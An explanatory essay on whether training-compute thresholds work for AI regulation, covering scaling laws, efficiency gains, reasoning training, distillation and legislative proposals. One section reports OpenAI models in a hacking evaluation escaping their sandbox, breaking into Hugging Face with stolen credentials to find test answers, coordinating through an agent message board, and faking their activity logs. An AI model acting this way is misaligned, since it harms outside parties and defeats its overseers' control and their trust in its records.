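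Developers score a newly pre-trained model by its *loss*. They give it text it was not trained on, record the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. They often convert the result to *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of six means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among six equally likely tokens.

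In 2020 a team working with OpenAI, led by the physicist Jared Kaplan, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 2.0 becomes about 1.78 and the perplexity falls from 7.4 to 5.9. Because the curve is regular, developers can train a few small models, extend the curve, and forecast the loss of a large model before training it. Researchers call such curves *scaling laws*.

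The curve assumes that developers use compute well. In 2022 the AI laboratory DeepMind compared two of its models trained with roughly the same compute, about 5 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. One had 280 billion parameters. The other had 70 billion but was trained on nearly five times as much text, and it scored 67.6% on a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 60% for the larger model. Until then, most laboratories had been building models too large for their training data.

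### From prediction error to test scores

Users care about what a model can do, and test scores follow compute less closely than loss does. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicted the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a "ladder" of much smaller ones. The predictions came within 2 percentage points on four of eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores also fluctuated between copies of the same model saved at nearby points in training.

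That is a respectable forecast, but training the two models took only about 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, hundreds of times less than California's threshold. They were also raw models, which had not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into a product.

Much of the scatter comes from that further training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which covers thousands of public models, reports that two teams with the same budget can end up with models of very different ability. For each test, the paper therefore estimates the best score a developer can reliably reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the average score. This upper edge followed an S-shaped curve, and it stayed in place as new models came out for most tests, though not for mathematical reasoning.

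An upper edge is more useful than an average to a regulator setting a threshold, who needs to know how capable a model below it could be. But the edge describes only public models, which don't include the strongest ones.

Release date competes with training compute as a predictor of what AI models can do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared forecasts of AI agents' performance on practical tasks, using either release date or the logarithm of training compute to predict performance directly or through a general ability score. The researchers chose release date for their own predictions. Release date can predict well only because the things that improve models, including better methods, advance over time.

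### What 10^26 FLOP buys two years later

Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range from five months to fourteen. If h is the halving time in months, the compute needed after t months is

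C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. With h at eight months and t at 24, a developer needs an eighth of the original compute. The table applies the formula to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Halving time | Fall per year | Compute to match the model two years later | What 10^26 FLOP is worth by then, in today's FLOP | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
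| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 47 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 | 27 months |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 17 months |

On the middle estimate, a model that needed to cross California's line in 2025 would need little more than the EU's line in 2027.

The estimate is old, and people disagree about what drove the trend. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online exchange on that question, researchers who tried to account for Epoch's figure point out that both studies stop in the first half of 2023. Neither covers reinforcement learning or newer ways of handling long documents, which the researchers consider important. The stable upper edges in the study of public models are also hard to reconcile with an eightfold gain every two years. Perhaps the gains went mostly into abilities that those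 tests do not measure well. Mathematics, the one exception to that stability, is also where practice after pre-training helps most.

Historically, compute may have mattered more than ideas. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* notes that Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 how statistics could predict the next piece of an English text, and that the first artificial neuron of the modern kind dates from 1957. The essay concludes that algorithms were probably not what held AI back. That is a fair reading of seventy years in which ideas came before the computers needed to use them, but it is less reassuring about a period in which companies have both.

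In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI argues that a change in how developers produce ability is a harder problem for the threshold than the fall in the pre-training compute needed to reach a given ability. It says lawmakers could deal with that fall by lowering the threshold every year or two.

### Practice after pre-training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so the total was nearly the same as pre-training compute. Since then, developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems at length.

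Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high, which it believes share the same pre-trained base. The reasoning training for o1-high probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train that base.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, postgraduate science questions | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5, hard competition problems | 50% | 95% |

Epoch AI thinks the scores would hardly have moved if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pre-training. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero offers a cleaner comparison, because its developers published scores from before and after the additional training. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used to train its base model.

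If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 10% to train it to reason, the total is 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's 10^26 threshold. That model may be far better at science than one over the threshold that was pre-trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and had no reasoning training. Counting the compute from every training stage doesn't solve this problem, because the total gives each operation equal weight.

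The advantage should shrink. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up in about three and a half to seven months. After that it can grow only as fast as the developer's total supply of chips, and it should start to show up in total training compute.

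### Learning from a bigger model

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called *distillation*. The small model learns from the probabilities that the large one gives to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the text alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta trained the smaller models in its Llama 4 family partly from a larger one called Behemoth.

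Distillation weakens a compute threshold more than ordinary efficiency gains do. A company that has trained one very large model can use it to produce smaller ones that inherit part of its ability, and the usual counts for those models leave out the compute used to train the large one. A rule that applies to the developer still covers the company because of the original training run, but a rule that applies to each model separately does not cover the smaller models that people actually use.

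Some of the computation behind a model is even less directly part of its training total. Epoch AI gives the example of separate models that grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited such graders for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, learned partly from practice tasks that other models had written, including the tools and marking schemes. Nobody yet knows how much a computing operation used for grading improves a model's abilities, compared with one used for pre-training.

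### More computation per answer

A finished model can also do better by working longer. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo warned in January 2025 that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs were the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Tools have a similar effect. OpenAI's o3 scored much better when it could run code and search the web, with no additional training.

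Inference compute also determines how many copies of a model can work at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A thousand agents working together on a network can do things that one agent cannot, even though the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

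### Claude models under the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of AI ability, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. LessWrong user backslashN reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training.

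McCandlish concluded that training compute tracks frontier AI progress less closely than people expect, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

He gave no total for any model and did not say which ones had pushed the frontier. "Most" could also exclude the largest models. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but McCandlish used the figure to argue for rules that would cover more of the company's own models, and he conceded that publishing it would help competitors. The claim is also consistent with what Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025. The company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger, according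 to the software developer Simon Willison's blog.

On the same day, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss of the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's own curve two weeks before. Kaplan warned that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect what a model learns there. The charts end with three unreleased models from August, September and November. The last had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher general ability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)), so loss and ability were still moving together at the top of the range.

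### Estimates for the largest models

Outsiders had put the training compute of the leading models well above 10^26 FLOP. *my picture of the present in ai*, a discussion on LessWrong, contains an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model nicknamed Spud. The estimate is based on electrical power. A 300-megawatt site can run about 200,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10^20 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Over three months at 40% utilisation, that comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov, gives the same figure for "probably Mythos 5".

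In 16-bit arithmetic, the same run would total about 6 × 10^26. Both totals are far above California's threshold, but the number format alone changes the total by a factor of two, which is large compared with the gap McCandlish described.

His post led Nesov to revise some guesses. Nesov had put the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly the output of 50,000 H100s. The new guess was about 25,000 H100s working in 16-bit. The smaller training run halved the estimate, and counting in 16-bit instead of 8-bit operations halved it again, to about 7.5 × 10^25. Nesov still thought that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, were above 10^26.

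Nesov also suspected that Opus 4.8 was trained partly using Mythos 5. If so, some of the apparent efficiency in McCandlish's figure is compute that Anthropic used on another model. It is impossible to tell from McCandlish's statement without a list of which models were used to train which others.

Counts of models above each threshold rest on estimates of this kind. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10^25 by mid-2025, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring put only a handful above 10^26 in the summer of 2026. Revising the estimate for the Opus 4 models from 3 × 10^26 to 7.5 × 10^25 would remove them from the 10^26 list but leave them on the 10^25 list. Because so few models are above 10^26, a few wrong estimates can change that list substantially.

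### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in an isolated network whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

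The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the intrusion at Hugging Face, cites 17,600 hacking actions by one released model and one unreleased model between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that agents were using to leave each other notes, and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs (Mission Local, a San Francisco news site).

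California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, an official of that office, said at the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

According to IT之家, McCandlish later said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation. Sources in California gave different explanations. The Assembly's briefing says that developers must report incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and no one has said that the break-in caused any of these. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

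In November, California published a report on strengthening its AI laws. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists wider incident reporting among the main recommendations, along with mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to order a shutdown. Wider reporting would address a definition of harm that is too narrow, but the list does not include a change to the compute threshold.

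Training compute may also have kept the incident from being reportable. The reporting duty concerns models above 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI has not published the totals for the two models involved. But the incident did not meet the law's harm test, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made it reportable unless the legislature had also changed the list of harms.

A statement by State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, indirectly supports this. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. That bill also applied only to models above 10^26 FLOP, and only if they met a minimum training cost, so Wiener evidently does not think the models were too small.

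Europe's experience is similar. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, yet according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute, OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. LawAI thinks this may be partly because of uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

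Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that governments were overestimating how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at what scale. In one of her examples, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion, within a year of its release and with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Governor Gavin Newsom used a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 two months after the paper, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

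Defenders of training compute as a metric mostly accept these facts but dispute what follows from them. Heim and Koessler wanted compute only as a first filter, which does not have to rank models correctly. Epoch AI agrees, and expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. It also notes that regulators can audit a compute total afterwards and compare it across companies. Llama 3 beating Falcon a year later is consistent with this view, as long as the best models of 2024 were still among the largest that year.

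So Hooker needs to show that models below the line are dangerous now, whereas defenders need to show that the most dangerous models at any time are above it. McCandlish's post helps her more than anything published in 2024, because it indicates that some models that were at the frontier in their day were below 10^26. A defender can reply that the strongest Claude models are probably above it, and that a line ten times lower would very likely have caught the rest. But if the line has to fall tenfold within a few years of its adoption, the filter works only as long as somebody keeps resetting it.

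Better data could settle much of the argument, but developers would have to publish each model's compute by stage, list its teacher models, and report its results on tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Researchers could then measure the delay between the first model above the compute threshold to show an ability and the first model below it to do so. If the delay is several years, a compute filter gives regulators time to prepare. Nesov guesses that the training methods of 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with those methods could already match it with 10^26.

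## Deciding whether to repair, supplement or replace a compute threshold

Some of the strongest Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so California may already need to lower its threshold, about a year after adopting it. The table compares training compute with the three military metrics by the four ways a proxy metric can fail. It counts years from 1922 for tonnage, 1976 for yield, 1987 for missile range and 2023 for training compute, when the United States issued the first compute threshold.

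| | Tons | Kilotons | Range and payload | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | False cruiser weights, 9 years | Inflated estimates of Soviet yields, at once | Black Shaheen's range at sea level, under 15 years | Rival rules for counting synthetic data, 2 years |
| More power per unit | Welded hulls and lighter engines, 12 years | New fuze on the W76 warhead, 33 years | Chemical and biological warheads, 6 years | Better training methods, at once |
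| An uncounted factor | Night torpedo attacks, 20 years | Accuracy, 1 year | Precise guidance, about 35 years | Longer computation per answer, 1 year |
| Power moving elsewhere | Carriers, 7 years | Warheads too powerful to test in full, 4 years | Light drones, about 35 years | Small models taught by large ones, 2 years |

All four problems appeared within two years for training compute, compared with two of the twelve military entries, though another observer might pick different events. Problems appeared faster for compute partly because a navy needed years to build a better cruiser, while an AI developer can use a better method in its next model. Researchers have also watched compute much more closely than anyone in the 1920s watched tonnage, so they notice problems sooner.

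### Where the comparison fails

Most AI thresholds are triggers for duties, so mistakes matter less than they did with the naval and test caps, but they become more serious as the duties grow. If a company needed a government licence to release any model above the threshold, the trigger would work much like a cap.

Models are also easier to copy than warships. A second *Bismarck* would have cost Germany about as much as the first, but a developer can copy a trained model in hours and keep improving it with new tools or further training. Navies could scrap ships, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a threshold that identifies the model only after that does little good.

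Evaluators can test part of an AI model's power without a war, which is an advantage over warships. They can give the model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. The nearest naval equivalent was the U.S. Navy's 1929 exercise off Panama, where umpires had to decide which carriers would have sunk. AI tests miss things too, but a regulator can repeat them and act on the results.

AI companies also answer to governments, whereas no higher authority could hold the treaty powers to their commitments. Britain did not even complain about the overweight *Gorizia*. The European Commission can demand information from a company and fine it, so a definition too complicated for rival states might work within one jurisdiction. An international cap on training would not have that advantage.

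### Lowering the line

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for US law published in June, combines a compute threshold with a financial one. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Among other duties, these developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator review it.

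David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He argues that it is about a hundred times below the leading models, at roughly 10^27, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He had already attacked a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

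Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer separates large companies from small ones. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, a run of 10^25 costs perhaps ten million, which many start-ups can afford. But 10^27 is an outside estimate for the largest models, and much of the frontier is below that. Anthropic's June proposal also includes financial tests. The table applies the proposal and California's law, SB 53, to three invented companies.

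| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue, all from AI | AI research spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million | $80 million | Outside | Outside |
| Rich start-up with few customers | 1.5 × 10^26 | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties only | Inside |
| Large company with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $4 billion | $5 billion | Outside | Inside |

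Sacks is worried about companies like the first, which the proposal would leave alone. His objection would succeed against a bill without the money tests. In August he had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing need not give established firms control of the rules.

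Lowering a threshold is simple. The naval powers did it in 1936, when they cut the maximum for light cruisers from 10,000 tons to 8,000. But a compute threshold has to be lowered repeatedly as training methods improve. On Epoch AI's middle estimate of that progress, better methods would offset a tenfold cut in 27 months.

### Revising it on a schedule

The first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology carries out the review and accepted public comments until June 2026. It must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, so if Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations, California would probably do the same.

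The department can only recommend changes. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, its author responded to opponents by removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have given a state agency power to set the compute figure. In Europe, Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold by a legal act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

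Under SB 53, a change recommended in January 2027 could pass that autumn and would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after the governor signed the law. In that time, the compute needed to reach a given ability could fall tenfold, according to the middle estimate. A yearly review is therefore too slow if each revision needs a new statute.

Giving an agency the power to revise a threshold makes the rules less certain for companies, and the agency could use that power to favour or punish particular firms. Anthropic wants yearly agency review with court oversight and other safeguards. LawAI compares thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though nobody can prove that 65 miles an hour is right and 66 is wrong. It expects compute thresholds to need updating.

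### How Washington updated its limits on computer exports

The United States has long experience of revising a similar threshold. To slow the spread of nuclear weapons and other military technology, it required licences to export fast computers to certain countries. In the 1990s officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The table lists the main increases in the maximum speed of computers that companies could sell without a licence to civilian buyers in Russia, China, India and similar countries.

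| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every sixteen months. But nearly four years passed without an increase, and then several came within thirty months. Officials raised the limit because ordinary office machines kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised that the US government considered its new desktop computer a weapon, since it was fast enough to fall under the controls. President Clinton had already announced a higher limit, but a 1997 law made him wait 180 days for Congress to review part of the change. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

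Raising the MTOPS threshold for computer exports did not fix the measure, because buyers could link many slower machines into one fast system. Congress's auditors concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a formula that gave one kind of processor three times the weight of another. Like the gun factors of 1929, the weights reflected a judgement about which work mattered.

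When the US government restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, it used both a chip's speed and the rate at which the chip exchanged data with others. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links. A year later the government dropped the link test and counted speed per unit of chip area instead. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow enough to pass but had very fast memory, a feature the formula did not measure. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

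The chip formula's method of multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation is worth borrowing, because it gives a chip roughly the same score in any common number format. Multiplying outsiders' 8-bit and 16-bit estimates for Anthropic's largest model by their bit counts gives roughly 10^28 for both.

Export limits on computers only needed to rise, because controlling a computer that anyone could buy was pointless. Lawmakers would raise a training-compute threshold to keep up with the largest models, but lower it to keep covering models that pose a given danger.

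### A line that follows the frontier

A relative threshold would cover any model trained with at least, say, a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. No one would have to argue over a new figure each year, and small firms would stay below the threshold. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed something close to this, which was to test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and raise the threshold if none turn up.

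But a model does not become less dangerous because larger ones are trained. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26, and the largest runs grow fourfold a year. Two years later the threshold is 1.6 × 10^27, while better methods have cut the compute needed to match today's 10^26 model to about 1.3 × 10^25. A model that regulators thought worth testing now would then be about 130 times below the threshold, and far more people could train it.

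Developers also rarely publish their compute totals, so a company could not tell whether a relative threshold applied to it. The regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce the result. SALT II's relative definition of a "heavy" missile worked because the comparison missile stayed the same.

A relative compute threshold is probably best for spotting new abilities when they first appear. For an ability that regulators already know is dangerous, the threshold has to fall over time.

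### Adding money and other tests

Lawmakers have mostly supplemented compute thresholds with financial ones. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic suggested a threshold of about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and it later raised the revenue figure fivefold. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six tests of a company's size: valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, training compute above 10^26 FLOP, and more than 500 staff working on AI. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

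The 1929 naval yardstick multiplied its factors together, so each government could dispute every weight. The AI proposals avoid weights by joining tests with "and" or "or", but the choice between the two has large effects. It is why the rich start-up in the table above would face the main duties under Anthropic's proposal but not under SB 53.

Financial thresholds are easy to audit, but they measure the company instead of the model. A small laboratory could stay below all of them while training a capable model to imitate a larger one. Financial thresholds are therefore a poor way to find dangerous models, though they work well for exempting firms that cannot afford compliance.

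### Triggering on measured ability

A law could instead apply its duties to any model that passes a set test of a skill such as hacking or weapons biology. Anthropic says such a threshold may make sense once dangerous models need less compute.

Someone then has to test every model to find the few that matter. Transformer argued that this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on harmless models, which is a good reason to keep using compute to decide which models to test. Tests and testers are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that its plan to override state laws was much more developed than its measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors.

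A developer can also get a low score for its model by testing it badly, for instance without tools. START I dealt with the same trick in missile tests by setting a calculated floor for throw-weight. The equivalent for AI models would be to score each one with the best tools and prompting that outside testers know.

The required level of danger matters as much as the test. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

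The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of less than 1% existential risk a month, and notes that such a system would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run well. A 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year, so this limit would be very permissive. Assessors would also need to tell 1% from 2%, which no present method can do reliably, so their estimates would depend mostly on whom the government hired.

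### Counting use and limiting the pace of research

A law could add a threshold for inference compute, perhaps the total a company uses to run one model in a month. That would cover thousands of agents working together, but it would also cover a popular homework helper. To distinguish them, the rule would have to account for the number of users and the length of each task, and both would need definitions that people could dispute.

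A more urgent worry in late 2026 is that a company could use most of its computers to have AI build better AI. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which models design their successors without people. Some proposals would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think California could take up this idea early next year, as they write in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary use on the same chips, much as naval officials had to distinguish the *Nelson*'s protective water from its normal load.

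Amodei proposes limits based on time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits against full recursive self-improvement among five principles for a law. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

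If a company finished four new models a year, a 14-day wait before using each one for research would total 56 days. A 90-day wait would total 360, so each model would become available for research at about the time its successor arrived. The wait would slow researchers but not stop them, because they could keep using older models. Auditors could easily count the days, but they would still have to decide which uses amount to improving the next model.

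The closest precedent for a waiting period is President Carter's 1977 proposal to limit missile flight tests, which was meant to slow improvements in accuracy. Both are caps, so a mistake in defining a waiting period would do more damage than a mistake in defining a reporting trigger.

### What California, Carnegie and Congress proposed

California's November 2026 report relies less on distinguishing between companies. The Governor of California says the mandatory standards it recommends would apply to all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. Baseline standards for all companies would remove the incentive to stop just below 10^26 FLOP, but they would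 bring back the burden on small firms that the threshold was meant to avoid.

The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, published a guide to carrying out SB 53 that month. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It defends starting with disclosure because lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait. It also calls for a stronger system of evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents, both of which would help show when the compute threshold has stopped working.

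In Congress, the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, tiered developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December there were three main bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

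| Bill | Who evaluates models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, and limits on the pace of development |

The SAFE draft would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so the centre could use this clause to impose a true compute cap. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. On the middle estimate, better methods would cut the compute needed for a given ability almost fivefold in that time, so any compute figure written into the text would be out of date by the time it took effect.

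### A checklist for any proposed threshold

1. Find out whether crossing the line brings paperwork, a licence or a ban. The heavier the consequence, the better the measure has to be.
2. Ask whether a developer can tell before training starts that the rule will apply.
3. Calculate one model's total under every plausible reading of the definition. If the readings put it on different sides of the line, the definition needs more work.
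4. Ask who could check the figure without the developer's help, and how large their error would be.
5. Test the best models just below the line for the abilities that worry the lawmakers.
6. Estimate how long better methods will take to cut the necessary compute tenfold, and compare that with the time needed to change the rule.
7. Work out the cheapest way for a developer to stay below the line and keep most of the ability, such as learning from a larger model.
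8. Identify who can move the line, in which direction, and who can stop them.
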